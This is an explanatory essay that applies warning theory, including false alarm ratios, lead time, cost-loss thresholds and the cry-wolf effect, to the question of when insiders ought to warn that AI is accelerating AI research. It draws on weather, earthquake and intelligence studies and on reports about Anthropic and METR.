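# False alarms, missed warnings and the credibility of AI acceleration alerts

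## What warnings are, how they fail, and what an AI acceleration warning would say

A warning is a claim that some harm may be coming, addressed to someone who can still do something about it. Weather services warn of tornadoes and hurricanes, seismologists of earthquakes, and intelligence agencies of attacks. In 2026 a newer warning entered public debate, that artificial intelligence has begun to speed up the research that produces better artificial intelligence. Most of the people in a position to give this warning work inside AI companies or have special access to them, and much of what they know is confidential. They can go wrong in two ways. They can raise a false alarm by warning of a danger that does not arrive, after which their audience may give less weight to their next statement. They can also hold back until the danger is plain, which leaves governments and the public no time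 to prepare. A harmful event that comes without a warning is a miss.

The concepts needed for this choice come from older fields, mainly weather, earthquakes and war. Intelligence agencies have argued over the definition of a warning for some sixty years. Proctor (2023), in *(Re)defining Warning*, reviewed the American literature and found three recurring ideas: a warning is a communication, it arrives in time to be useful, and it convinces. Cynthia Grabo, one of the earliest writers on the subject, held that no warning exists until the policymaker has received it and recognized it as one. On this view, an engineer who notices that models are improving faster than before and writes an internal memo has made a finding but has not yet warned anybody.

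Who a warning is addressed to matters as much as its wording. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) drew attention to a line in the filing for Anthropic's share offering. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration due to AI. In an amended filing on November 10, it wrote that it had met the threshold. Both statements were addressed to prospective shareholders, who could decide whether to buy, while legislators who might act on the danger had to come across them on their own.

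Convincing people is the awkward part of the definition. In *Beyond the Binary*, Ikani (2025) describes a warning as passing through analysis, delivery and reception, and says it can fail at each stage. Ikani also notes that analysts who want to be heard may simplify their findings. Even a sound warning can fail at reception. In early 2022, American intelligence warned correctly that Russia could invade Ukraine, but the French and German governments did not believe it. Ikani attributes much of their disbelief to the American intelligence failure over Iraq two decades earlier.

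### Hits, misses, false alarms and correct silences

Every occasion on which someone might warn ends in one of four ways.

| | Harm follows | No harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | Hit | False alarm |
| **No warning** | Miss | Correct silence |

Correct silences go unnoticed, though they usually make up most of the record, and people who forget them tend to confuse two measures of error. For example, if 20 of 1,000 occasions are dangerous, an indicator might fire on 18 of those 20 and also on 98 of the 980 safe ones.

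| | Dangerous | Safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Indicator fires** | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| **Indicator silent** | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| **Total** | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

The false alarm rate is the share of safe occasions on which a warning goes out, here 98 of 980, or 10%. The false alarm ratio is the share of warnings that are false alarms, here 98 of 116, or 84%. An engineer testing this indicator would quote the 10% and be fairly pleased, but people living with its warnings would find that about five in six were false.

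The gap comes from the rarity of the danger. There are 49 safe occasions for every dangerous one, so a tenth of the safe occasions is a much bigger number than nine-tenths of the dangerous ones. Keep the indicator exactly as it is but make half of the 1,000 occasions dangerous, and it produces 450 hits and 50 false alarms, a ratio of only 10%. In general, if *p* is the share of occasions that are dangerous, *H* the share of dangerous occasions on which the indicator fires, and *F* the false alarm rate, then

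false alarm ratio = *F*(1 − *p*) / [*F*(1 − *p*) + *Hp*]

If *p* is 2% and *H* is 90%, *F* would have to fall from 10% to about 1.8% for even half of the warnings to come true.

False alarm figures look quite different for a common event such as rain. CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research partnership, uses an invented year of daily forecasts in its guide to checking them. The forecaster predicts rain on 120 days and is wrong on 38 of them. The year has 260 dry days, so the false alarm rate is 15%, worse than the indicator's, but the false alarm ratio is just 32%. CAWCR also cautions against judging a forecaster by the plain share of correct calls, because quiet days dominate that share when events are rare. The indicator above is right 900 times in 1,000, but one that never fired would be right 980 times and miss all 20 dangers.

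Warning systems for rare dangers tend to have high false alarm ratios. In the United States, 76% of tornado warnings in 2003 were false alarms, according to Barnes, Gruntfest and colleagues (2007) in *False alarms and close calls*. They called this figure a false alarm *rate*, but it is a ratio. A rate of 76% would mean that forecasters issued warnings on about three out of four occasions when no tornado occurred. The team addressed the mistake in a *CORRIGENDUM* (2009) headed "False Alarm Rate or False Alarm Ratio?", where they also acknowledged that they had laid out their two-by-two table the wrong way round.

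An average spot in California feels about two earthquakes a decade. PreventionWeb's *California earthquake early-warning system will mean false alarms* reports that a system with an excellent chance of catching both will probably also send four false warnings in that time, which makes its false alarm ratio about two-thirds. Its false alarm rate depends on how the quiet time is divided. Counted by day, the system errs on four of roughly 3,650 days, or 0.1%; counted by hour, the rate is far smaller. For AI acceleration, there is no obvious way to divide the quiet time, and no long record of past warnings to calculate a ratio from.

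The table also works only if someone can tell afterwards which column an occasion belongs in. With a tornado, that is usually possible. But as Ikani notes, a warning that leads people to prevent the harm looks like a false alarm. And someone who warns of a one-in-five chance of harm has not predicted that it will happen. Mackie, in *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note from University College London's Warning Research Centre, compares such a warning to fire insurance, since an owner whose house does not burn down was not necessarily wrong to insure it.

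### Lead time

Lead time is the time between a warning and the event it concerns. In an interview quoted by Proctor (2024), John Bird, a former US national intelligence officer for warning, said that "warning that comes too late is not warning, it is entertainment." The lead time needed depends on what the recipient has to do. Proctor says it should leave time both to make a decision and to carry it out. The last-minute messages about a Japanese attack reached Pearl Harbor on the morning of December 7, 1941, which Ikani says may have been too late for effective military action. For emerging technologies, officials may have to make decisions about research and budgets years ahead.

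Waiting usually improves the evidence but leaves less time to act. Earthquake alerts show this trade-off. Small and large earthquakes begin alike, so an alert system cannot predict at the start how big a rupture will become and can only follow it as it grows. *The limits of earthquake early warning* (Minson, Meier and colleagues, 2018) calculates the consequences for an ideal system with no delays of its own. If a person 65 km from the rupture wants an alert only for strong shaking, above 10% of the acceleration of gravity, the system has to wait about 18 seconds, until it can detect that a magnitude 8 earthquake is developing. The waves that carry most strong shaking travel at 3.5 km a second and arrive after about 18.6 seconds, so the person gets roughly half a second of warning. If the same person will accept alerts for light shaking, above 2% of gravity, the system needs less than 4 seconds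 and the warning time grows to more than 14 seconds.

Many of those extra alerts will concern earthquakes that do no damage. In *The limits of earthquake early warning accuracy and best alerting strategy*, Minson, Baltay Sundstrom and colleagues (2019) still found that alerting people at levels of shaking well below those that cause damage gave the best overall performance, because it minimized missed alerts. That conclusion depends on taking cover being a small burden compared with the injuries it prevents, so it does not automatically apply to dangers that require a more burdensome response.

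A warning can also come too early. Proctor observes that the recipient may not have workable options yet, and an audience that hears an alarm long before anything happens may dismiss it as crying wolf.

With AI, the trade-off between waiting and acting early runs over months, and acceleration makes waiting riskier. Each new model adds a data point to the trend, so waiting provides more evidence. But if progress has doubled in speed, AI will advance as much while a law that takes a year to pass is being debated as it used to in two years.

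### Three claims in one warning

AI acceleration is faster progress in AI caused by AI systems doing part of AI research and development. Developers improve AI models partly by training them with more computing power and partly by finding better algorithms and training methods, which get more out of the same computing power. Finding better methods takes research, which involves having ideas, writing code, running experiments and interpreting the results. AI systems now do a growing part of this work.

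Someone who warns of AI acceleration may be claiming that progress has sped up, that AI is the main cause, or that each gain will make the next one come sooner. It is easy to shift from one claim to another.

Showing that AI progress has sped up requires scoring models from different dates on a common scale and finding that scores are rising faster than before. The result depends on which models are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, grants that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump, at Anthropic's Mythos model, and otherwise an unchanged rate. Mowshowitz considers that reading untenable once unreleased models are added, and their scores have to come from inside the company. The choice of tasks also matters. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied acceleration at Anthropic in 2026. Lorica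 (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that much of the study's evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, so the findings may not extend to messier work.

To show that AI is speeding up progress, a warner needs some idea of what would have happened without it, because progress can also quicken when a company buys more chips or hires more people. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, want companies to track measures such as how researchers divide their time and what share of research spending goes on capital, since benchmark scores may not reflect how far automation has gone in practice. Even then, more automation doesn't necessarily mean faster progress. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) raises the possibility that labs need more automation merely to keep up their present pace. So a company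 could truthfully report that AI writes nearly all of its code while its models improve no faster than before.

The numbers are also easy to misread, because making researchers faster does not make progress faster by the same factor. Cotra, who works at METR, considers a case in which overall progress doubles while computing power for training grows as before. Methods must then improve faster than overall progress, perhaps two to three times as fast as before. Researchers need computing power for experiments as well as their own labour, and if the two count equally, progress in methods varies with the square root of labour. Labour must therefore increase by a factor of four to nine. Cotra's guess for the present figure is higher, about ten, because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. The model is crude and Cotra calls the result very uncertain, but it does explain how Anthropic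 staff can informally report a twelvefold boost from AI while a chart of the company's progress shows a doubling. Warnings based on these two figures might be consistent even though they would seem to disagree.

Measurements of past progress can't settle whether acceleration will compound in the future. The argument that it will is that better models do more of the research, which yields better models sooner. Writers call the full version recursive self-improvement, the "RSI" of Mowshowitz's title. Cotra warns that if acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence within a year. But as easy ideas run out, AI's contribution has to keep growing just to maintain the faster pace. Useful evidence would show how that contribution changes from one model to the next and whether anything, such as a shortage of chips for experiments, is about to limit it. Anthropic redacted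 METR's analysis of bottlenecks, which Mowshowitz regrets, so outsiders have the least evidence about compounding, the claim with the highest stakes.

Anthropic's threshold covers only the speed-up and its cause. According to Cotra's summary, the company must observe or expect progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and AI must be a plausible explanation. The threshold doesn't require progress to be compounding, so a reader who concludes from it that runaway progress is under way is adding that claim. Suppose someone warns that AI has doubled the pace of progress and will double it again within a year. If progress then continues at only twice the old speed, the record will show that the warning was right about the first doubling but a false alarm about the second.

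### Who holds the evidence

In this section, a holder is any person or body with confidential evidence about AI acceleration. Developers hold the most. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's risk report of February 2026, lists internal tests of AI research ability, internal monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of how staff use the models. Employees see parts of this evidence through their work. Outside evaluators see what a developer agrees to show them. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), on the August report, drew on a private version of that report and extensive other non-public data. Officials can become holders by requesting evidence or compelling its disclosure, and Mowshowitz urges Congress to subpoena Anthropic for the full evidence.

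The audience for an AI acceleration warning can rarely check it. The public can read the main conclusions of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had taken place and whether its findings depended on them, so readers know roughly where evidence is missing. Even Cotra wrote about the assessment without having seen the unredacted text. Anthropic said it redacted the material because it could accelerate other developers. If that is right, publishing the evidence for an acceleration warning would add to the danger, unlike publishing the evidence for a tornado warning.

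METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that even with access to it, researchers at both organisations remained unsure what to make of it. Unlike a householder, who can check a tornado warning by looking out of the window, a legislator who doubts an acceleration warning has little to go on except who gave it, what they stood to gain, and how their last warning turned out.

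## How probable a danger must be before warning is worthwhile

By the time a danger is certain, it may be too late to act, so anyone with evidence of a danger has to decide how probable it must be before a warning does more good than silence. That probability is the warning threshold. Meteorologists have worked on this problem since the 1920s, and their basic answer can be derived in one line of algebra.

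### The cost-loss rule

Suppose that acting on a warning costs *C* and that, if the danger is real, acting avoids a loss *B*. Let *p* be the probability that the danger is real. Silence then costs *pB* on average, while a warning that people act on costs *C* whether or not anything happens. Warning is the cheaper choice when *pB* is greater than *C*, or

*p* > *C*/*B*

If acting costs 1 and avoids a loss of 100, the threshold is 1%.

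Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, applied the rule to Aesop's shepherd boy. Six villagers who each lose an hour's work worth $10 lose $60 in total, and a wolf might kill three sheep worth $200 each, or $600. The threshold is $60 divided by $600, or 10%, so the boy should have called for help whenever he thought the chance of a wolf exceeded that, even though as many as 90% of his calls might then have been false alarms. The villagers in the fable gave up on him after two or three, and Roulston and Smith suggest that his mistake may have been to overestimate how rational the villagers were.

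The 90% is a maximum, because a boy with a threshold of 10% also calls when he is half sure or nearly certain, and those calls come true more often. If he held every degree of belief equally often, only 45% of his calls would be false. But when dangers are rare, most of the occasions above a low threshold are only just above it, so the false alarm ratio moves towards 90%.

*B* covers only the part of the loss that action can prevent. If a town has time to move its people but not its buildings, the buildings don't count. A warning that comes too late, or goes to someone who can do nothing, has a *B* of zero, and no probability is high enough to justify it.

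### Adding the cost of lost credibility

In the simple rule, a false alarm costs only the wasted effort. Aesop's boy also lost his credibility. Let *K* be the harm that follows when a false alarm lowers a warner's credibility, and *M* the harm that follows when a miss does, since a forecaster who failed to foresee the last storm may get less of a hearing before the next one. The four outcomes then have these costs, leaving out any loss that nobody could have prevented:

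| | Harm follows | No harm follows |
|---|---|---|
| **Warning** | *C* | *C* + *K* |
| **No warning** | *B* + *M* | 0 |

On average, warning costs *C* + (1 − *p*)*K* and silence costs *p*(*B* + *M*). Warning is cheaper when

*p* > (*C* + *K*)/(*B* + *K* + *M*)

If *C* is again 1 and *B* is 100, the threshold is still 1% when *K* and *M* are zero. Raising *K* to 10 increases the threshold to 11/110, or 10%. Raising *M* to 10 as well lowers it only slightly, to 11/120, or about 9%.

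Equal penalties for the two errors do not come close to cancelling out, because when a danger has a probability of 1%, a warning is 99 times as likely to be a false alarm as silence is to be a miss. To bring the threshold back down to 1%, the penalty for a miss, *M*, would have to be 99 times as large as the penalty for a false alarm, *K*. A warner who worries equally about both kinds of embarrassment will therefore stay silent about many dangers that warrant a warning under the simple rule.

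A *K* of 10 is rather high, however. Suppose that one false alarm makes people ten percentage points less likely to act on the next warning, and that the next danger would also bring an avoidable loss of 100. The false alarm then does about 10 units of harm only if another danger is sure to come and the warner is sure to warn of it. If the chance that both happen is one in five, *K* is about 2 and the threshold is roughly 3%.

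Researchers have begun to include lost trust in their estimates of what forecasts are worth. Gulati, Sampson and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing economic value of skilled tropical cyclone forecasts at sites*, studied hurricane forecasts for military bases. According to FIU's *What's an accurate hurricane forecast worth?* (2026), their model covers injuries, evacuations and the long-term loss of public trust. The article puts the average cost of an injury at $133,066 but gives no figure for trust. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* describes another model with a penalty for trust lost through repeated false alarms, and reports that a forecast's value depends heavily on the assumptions about such penalties. Anyone who cites credibility as a reason to set a high threshold is therefore relying on a value for lost trust that nobody has measured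 well.

### Ninety-nine false alarms for one wolf

Some people who worry about AI risk argue from simple arithmetic that warners should stop being ashamed of false alarms. If a wolf attack does a hundred times as much harm as a needless alarm, it is worth raising up to 99 false alarms to stop one attack. Yet people who see real risks from AI are afraid to mention them because they assume they will get only one chance to warn and must save it for an undeniable danger, which makes them of little use as lookouts.

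The sum is correct. Ninety-nine false alarms and one true one cost 100 in total, the same as the attack would have, so the argument restates the 1% threshold. It also assumes that *K* is zero. If *K* is 10, the threshold is 10%, and the number of false alarms worth raising for each attack falls from 99 to nine. Defenders of the argument can answer that audiences should stop punishing people for unfulfilled warnings of unlikely dangers. That is a fair criticism, but a holder deciding what to do this month has to deal with the audience as it is.

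Another reply is that the people who respond to an alarm may weigh the harms differently from the person who raises it. The shepherd may think a wolf attack is a hundred times as bad as an alarm, while the neighbours, who own fewer of the sheep and do more of the running, think it only ten times as bad. If one alarm in 20 is real, the expected benefit of each alarm is five times its burden for the shepherd but only half its burden for the neighbours. The neighbours will stop coming, even though they judge the odds correctly. The shepherd's own threshold then no longer matters, because nobody acts on the alarm.

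A holder and a government can differ in the same way. An AI researcher who fears a catastrophe may sincerely set a threshold of 1%, while a minister who would have to defend the cost of slowing an industry sets it at 20%. If the researcher thinks the probability is 5%, an honest warning won't persuade the minister to act, and the researcher may be tempted to exaggerate the probability. Roulston and Smith recommend giving the probability itself. Each listener can then apply their own threshold, whereas a forecaster who says only "warning" or "no warning" has to guess both the audience's costs and its patience with false alarms.

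### Hurricanes and the value of waiting

Officials who order hurricane evacuations have to use a low threshold, because clearing a coast takes days and they must begin while the storm's track is still uncertain. Regnier (2008), in *Public Evacuation Decisions and Hurricane Track Uncertainty*, modelled storm movement using the historic tracks of Atlantic hurricanes. She found that officials who will accept at most a 10% chance of failing to evacuate before a hurricane strikes must also accept that at least 76% of their evacuations will be false alarms, and over 90% in some places. Many of the people who evacuated unnecessarily would see such a record as incompetence, but it results from how far ahead the officials had to decide.

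Officials could reduce both kinds of error if they needed less notice. Regnier estimated in the same study that deciding 48 hours ahead instead of 72 would save an average of hundreds of millions of dollars a year in evacuation costs around major population centres. *What Is Six Hours Worth?* (Regnier, 2020) examined the US National Hurricane Center's forecasts from 2014 to 2018. It found that in some regions, officials who have to decide 48 to 72 hours ahead could lower what Regnier calls the false alarm rate by more than 10% with every six hours they cut from that time. Wider roads or readier shelters would make this possible even if forecasting didn't improve, because officials could decide later, when the forecast is more accurate. A government that had already appointed inspectors and drafted emergency powers over AI could likewise wait for stronger evidence than one starting from nothing.

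The cost-loss rule compares warning now with never warning, but most warners can also wait and decide again later. *Roads or Radar*, by Kim and Bickel, models an official watching a storm who can ignore it, act or wait at each stage. The cost of ignoring it is the probability of a strike times the full loss. The cost of acting is the cost of an evacuation plus any loss it comes too late to prevent. The cost of waiting is the cost of gathering more information plus the expected cost of the best choice at the next stage. The official works backwards from landfall to find the cheapest choice at each earlier stage.

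Waiting for more evidence can be better than warning today, even when the danger's probability is well above the simple threshold. Suppose that *C* is still 1 and *B* is still 100, that the danger has a probability of 5%, and that a report due next week will settle whether it is real. Warning today means a loss of 1. Waiting means no loss if the danger is unreal, and a loss of 1 plus whatever harm the delay lets through if it is real. If the delay lets through 10 of the 100, the expected loss from waiting is 5% of 11, or 0.55, so waiting is better. If it lets through 50, the expected loss is 2.55, so warning today is better. The two are equal when the delay lets through 19. At a probability of 20%, that break-even point falls to 4, so the more probable the danger, the less harm a delay has to let through before warning today is better.

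Regnier and Harr (2006), in *A Dynamic Decision Model Applied to Hurricane Landfall*, estimated the value of this kind of planning with existing forecasts. In examples set in Norfolk, Virginia, and Galveston, Texas, anticipating later forecasts saved up to 8% compared with applying the simple rule afresh each time. This modest but useful saving depends on forecasts that reliably improve as the storm approaches. Evidence about AI acceleration does not improve on a predictable schedule, and METR found that having more of it does not always settle what it means.

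Officials who wait may also make the mistake of keeping a low estimate of the danger when they already expect to raise it. Kim and Bickel's model excludes this mistake by assuming that the average of the estimates an official might hold tomorrow equals the estimate the official holds today. An engineer who expects next month's test results to be more alarming than this month's should raise their estimate now, even if they wait to find out how bad the results are.

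### When trust depends on the record

A fixed *K* only crudely represents an audience that learns. Some researchers have instead modelled an audience whose response depends on the warner's record, and asked what threshold works best.

Roulston and Smith suppose that only a share of people comply with a warning. If that share is the same at every threshold, the best threshold is still *C*/*B*, because non-compliance reduces the costs and benefits of warning by the same proportion. But if people comply less as the false alarm ratio rises, the best threshold is higher. In their simplest version, every forecast probability is equally common and compliance equals the threshold, so a forecaster who warns only above 60% gets 60% of people to act. When acting costs next to nothing, the share of losses that warnings avoid is *t*(1 − *t*²), where *t* is both the threshold and the share of people who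 comply, and 1 − *t*² is the share of expected losses that fall on occasions with a warning. This product is largest when *t* is 1/√3, or about 58%, where warnings avoid 38% of losses. At a threshold of 1%, they avoid just 1%, because only 1% of people comply.

That result is close to the 60% threshold that the Met Office, the UK's national weather service, used at the time for early warnings of severe weather. Under the plain cost-loss rule, 60% looks far too high for storms that can do great damage but cost little to prepare for. Roulston and Smith suggest that imperfect compliance could justify it.

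They then varied how rare confident forecasts are and how intolerant people are of false alarms. With a *C*/*B* of 1%, raising the threshold helped most when confident forecasts were common and people were only mildly intolerant. The best threshold was then about 30%, and using it instead of 1% cut average costs by more than half. When confident forecasts were rare and people very intolerant, raising the threshold saved less than 5%, because such people respond only to near-certainty, which the forecaster can hardly ever offer. AI acceleration may well belong in this second group. If a legislature would act only on proof, a holder who keeps quiet at 10% in order to be believed at 30% loses time and gains very little.

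In Roulston and Smith's model, trust depends on the threshold and does not change from one warning to the next. Sawada, Kanai and Kotani (2022), in *Impact of cry wolf effects on social preparedness*, simulated 1,000 years of floods in a community whose trust, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises by 0.1 after a hit and falls by 0.1 after a false alarm or a miss. How well people prepare when a warning comes depends half on trust and half on their memory of past floods. In one run, a string of false alarms between years 430 and 440 lowered trust. When a severe flood came in year 452, the warning was correct, but the flood did more damage than in a comparison model where false alarms had no effect on trust.

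Sawada and colleagues found that a fairly high warning threshold minimised damage even when responding to a warning cost nothing. If false alarms did not affect trust, a forecaster could then warn at almost any probability. In the simulation, they reduce trust, so each one adds to the damage from later floods, and this added damage is equivalent to *K*. The best threshold rose further when a false alarm reduced trust eight times as much as a miss did. The choice of threshold also mattered more where high levees made floods rare, since a forecaster there has few chances to regain trust with a correct warning. These results follow from the assumption that false alarms reduce trust, which the simulation does not test.

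*The Cry Wolf Effect in Evacuation* (Rigos, Mohlin and Ronchi, 2019) presents a game in which an evacuee reasons about an authority's motives. The authority receives an alarming or calm signal, which is right with a known probability, and decides whether to order an evacuation. The evacuee sees the order but not the signal, and decides whether to leave. Giving an order has a fixed cost, such as calling out the police, and the authority loses a further sum if the evacuee leaves. When compliance is low, the authority pays the fixed cost for less benefit, so danger must be more probable before an order is worthwhile. In a worked example with a life and property loss of $1.5 million, this threshold is about 0.008% if the evacuee always obeys and 0.02% if the evacuee obeys one order in ten.

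The cry-wolf effect arises in this game when leaving costs the evacuee more, relative to the danger, than it costs the authority. The authority then wants people to leave even after a calm signal. Evacuees know this and discount its orders. Rigos and colleagues illustrate the effect with a signal that is right 80% of the time and an evacuee who loses $200 by leaving. These figures don't produce the effect, because at $200 the background danger alone would make the evacuee leave. The effect does appear if leaving costs $1,500. The authority then orders an evacuation on 42% of occasions, although the alarming signal arrives on only 20%, and the evacuee obeys 23% of the orders.

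If the signal is right 90% of the time, the problem disappears. The authority no longer wants to evacuate people after a calm signal, so it gives orders only after an alarming one, and people obey. Raising the cost of giving an order can have the same effect, but Rigos and colleagues consider that wasteful compared with better detection. An AI company's critics may be in the authority's position. If everybody knows that a group would favour a slowdown whatever the evidence showed, the audience learns little about the evidence from its warning, even when the group is honest.

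### Applying the rule to AI acceleration

Officials broadly agree on what a hurricane evacuation costs and what a strike would do, but people disagree about both the cost of slowing AI development and the loss this would avert. Suppose two people agree on the cost of slowing development for a time. If one thinks this would avert a loss 5 times as large as the cost, their threshold for a warning is a probability of 20%. If the other thinks the loss would be 1,000 times as large, their threshold is 0.1%. They could both estimate a probability of 2% from the same evidence and still disagree about whether a warning was premature. Critics who accuse someone of crying wolf may therefore be disputing the probability or the costs.

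The cost of protection can also determine which source of warnings is better to rely on. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* compares a forecasting system that catches more dangers with one that raises fewer false alarms. In some southern European cities, the first is better when protection is cheap and the second when it is expensive. Anyone choosing between an evaluator that warns readily and one that warns sparingly would face the same choice.

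The worst outcome of AI acceleration may also happen only once. There is no long record of how often a similar doubling of progress has run away, so *p* has to come from judgement. There is also less reason to minimise average losses, because a society may not get later occasions over which good and bad luck would even out. In *The Economic Value of Forecasts in Reducing Extreme Total Losses*, Stephenson (2025) compared minimising average losses with limiting extreme ones, using an example of 30 days in which one day is dangerous on average and protection costs a tenth of the loss. A false alarm rate of 8% minimises the average loss, while a rate of 23% is best for limiting the loss in an unusually bad month. With the forecasting skill that Stephenson assumed, the higher rate raises the share of dangerous days caught from about 47% to 75%. Someone who mainly wants to avoid the worst case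 should therefore warn more readily than the cost-loss rule recommends.

An irreversible disaster also changes the value of credibility. *K* measures harm to later warnings, and there may be none worth protecting after such a disaster, though there may be several before it. A holder might warn this year that AI has doubled the pace of research, and next year that each gain is bringing the next one sooner. The second warning is more serious, and a false alarm over the first could weaken it. *K* is therefore largest for early warnings and shrinks as the last opportunity to act approaches. Withholding a warning to preserve credibility is a mistake if there will be no better time to use it.

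The rule also assumes that the warning itself has no effect on the danger except through the protective action it prompts. A warning of AI acceleration might prompt a rival to speed up, either to avoid falling behind or because the evidence shows how to do it. Anthropic gave the second reason for redacting METR's findings. To allow for this, let *L* be the whole loss, *p* its probability if the holder stays silent, and *p*′ its probability after the warning and everything that follows from it. The holder should then warn when

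(*p* − *p*′)*L* > *C*

Suppose that *L* is 100, *C* is 1 and *p* is 5%. A warning that would lower the probability to 3% gains 2, which is more than *C*, so it is worthwhile. If rivals' reactions cancel most of the benefit and the probability falls only to 4.5%, the gain is 0.5 and the warning isn't worthwhile. A public warning might therefore be justified for a danger of 2% that publicity would nearly remove, but not for a very probable danger that publicity wouldn't reduce. Telling a regulator privately may change the answer for the holder, because it could prompt the same protection without informing rivals.

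### Asking for less

*C* depends on what the warner asks people to do, so asking for less lowers the probability at which a warning is worthwhile. US military bases prepare for tropical storms in steps. *Comprehensive Economic Value of Skilled Tropical Cyclone Conditions of Readiness* describes readiness levels that depend on the probability of 50-knot winds reaching the base within a certain time. According to FIU, preparations can range from securing facilities at lower levels to evacuating personnel and moving ships and aircraft at higher ones. A commander can have loose equipment tied down for a storm that will probably miss, and wait for a higher probability before sending the fleet to sea.

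For AI, a holder could ask for an independent inspection of the evidence before asking for a halt to development. Suppose that a halt costs 20 and would avoid a loss of 100, so that a call for one needs a probability of 20%. An inspection costs 0.1. If the danger is real, the inspectors have a 50% chance of recognising it, and a halt follows. If it isn't, they have a 5% chance of ordering a halt by mistake. The request gains 80 whenever the inspectors catch a real danger, since the halt still has to be paid for, and it loses 20 whenever they halt development needlessly. On average it gains

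40*p* − (1 − *p*) − 0.1

which is positive when *p* is above about 2.7%. Nearly all of that threshold comes from the inspectors' possible mistakes, and very little from the price of the inspection.

Between 20% and about 32%, asking for an inspection is still better than calling for a halt. At 25%, calling for a halt would gain 5, while asking for an inspection would gain more than 9, because the inspection usually avoids a needless halt. Above about 32%, the risk that the inspectors will miss the danger outweighs that benefit. A holder with these figures should stay silent below 2.7%, ask for an inspection between 2.7% and 32%, and call for a halt above that. The upper boundary is lower if delay during the inspection would do harm.

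Asking for less may also lower *K*. If a holder says only that the evidence deserves a closer look, an inspection that finds nothing doesn't prove them wrong, because they haven't predicted a disaster. But a request for inspection that describes catastrophe as imminent will look like a false alarm if none arrives.

Whether an inspection is worth requesting also depends on how well the inspectors can recognise a real danger. If they would recognise one only 10% of the time, the probability of danger at which a request becomes worthwhile rises from 2.7% to about 12%. Inspectors who saw only the redacted version of METR's assessment might recognise a real danger no more often than that, so a holder who asks for an inspection should also ask that the inspectors see the full evidence.

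## Whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings

The cry-wolf effect occurs when people respond less to later warnings because earlier ones proved false. A warner who expects one false alarm to make people ignore the next warning will set a high threshold and stay silent about many real dangers. Whether that is prudent depends on how people respond to false alarms. Roulston and Smith assumed something like the cry-wolf effect in their model of the best threshold. Researchers who have studied people threatened by tornadoes and hurricanes disagree about how strong the effect is, and some have found almost no sign of it.

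In Aesop's fable, the villagers stopped coming because they had learned that the boy lied about seeing a wolf. A forecaster who warns of a tornado because radar shows a dangerous storm isn't lying, even if no tornado forms. People can fairly conclude from the false alarm that such storms often don't produce tornadoes, but it gives them no reason to doubt the forecaster's honesty.

Many people don't distinguish an honest warning that fails from a dishonest one. In *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect* (2015), Trainor, Nagele and colleagues asked residents of American counties that had just had a tornado or a tornado warning to define a false alarm. About 41% described a reasonable warning of something that didn't happen, such as a funnel cloud that never touched down. Another 35% described a warning given without good cause, and some of them mentioned forecasters lying. About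 7% described siren tests and faults, and 2% said that with tornadoes there was no such thing as a false alarm. Part of the audience may therefore see an honest forecaster whose warning fails as much like the boy who cried wolf.

Psychological research on false alarms began with Shlomo Breznitz of the University of Haifa, who published *Cry Wolf: The Psychology of False Alarms* in 1984. According to the science magazine Nautilus, Breznitz threatened people in a laboratory with painful shocks, then cancelled the shocks, and found that every false alarm made people trust the warnings less. People facing a storm can also look at the sky, watch television or ask a neighbour, so the same loss of trust may not change what they do.

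### Evidence for the effect

The share of tornado warnings that are false, called the false alarm ratio, varies across the United States. *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) used this variation to look for a cry-wolf effect in tornado deaths and injuries from 1986 to 2004. Other things being equal, tornadoes killed and injured more people where the ratio was higher. An increase of one standard deviation in the ratio, a fairly ordinary difference between areas, raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%.

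A weather service that lowers its warning threshold detects more tornadoes but also issues more false alarms. Simmons and Sutter found that false alarms and lead times affected casualties by about the same amount. They concluded that the US National Weather Service could not reduce casualties by lowering or raising its threshold. If so, *K*, the harm that a false alarm does to later warnings, was large enough to cancel the benefit of a lower threshold.

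Trainor and colleagues asked people directly what they did when the siren sounded, which casualty figures don't show. They telephoned households after 17 severe weather events between 2008 and 2010, finished calling within about a month of each event, and completed 804 interviews. People in counties with higher false alarm ratios were less likely to have done anything to protect themselves. The team's estimates imply that for every additional ten percentage points in a county's ratio, the odds of taking any protective action were about 18% lower, and the odds of taking shelter, as opposed to doing nothing, were about 39% lower. Lacking a family emergency plan was associated with as large a drop in protective action as an extra 38 percentage points in the ratio.

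Trainor and colleagues believed this was the first direct quantitative evidence linking false alarm ratios to protective behaviour, and they urged significant caution in interpreting it. Their response rate was only 11%. They also averaged each county's ratio over three years that included the year of the event itself. If the warning for that event was a false alarm, it raised the county's ratio, and people may have done less that day simply because they saw little to fear.

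A laboratory experiment avoids such problems by assigning people to different numbers of false alarms. In *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making*, LeClerc and Joslyn (2015) had students decide whether to salt a town's roads before cold nights. PR Newswire's *Bad Weather Warnings Most Effective If Probability Included, New Research Suggests* (2015) gives the details. Salting cost $1,000 and the penalty for not salting before a freeze was $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of a freeze exceeded 20%. Some of the 354 students received advice from a computerised aid. For one group, it recommended salting 45 times, and 29 of those recommendations (64%) were false alarms. For another, it recommended salting 56 times, and 38 (68%) were false alarms.

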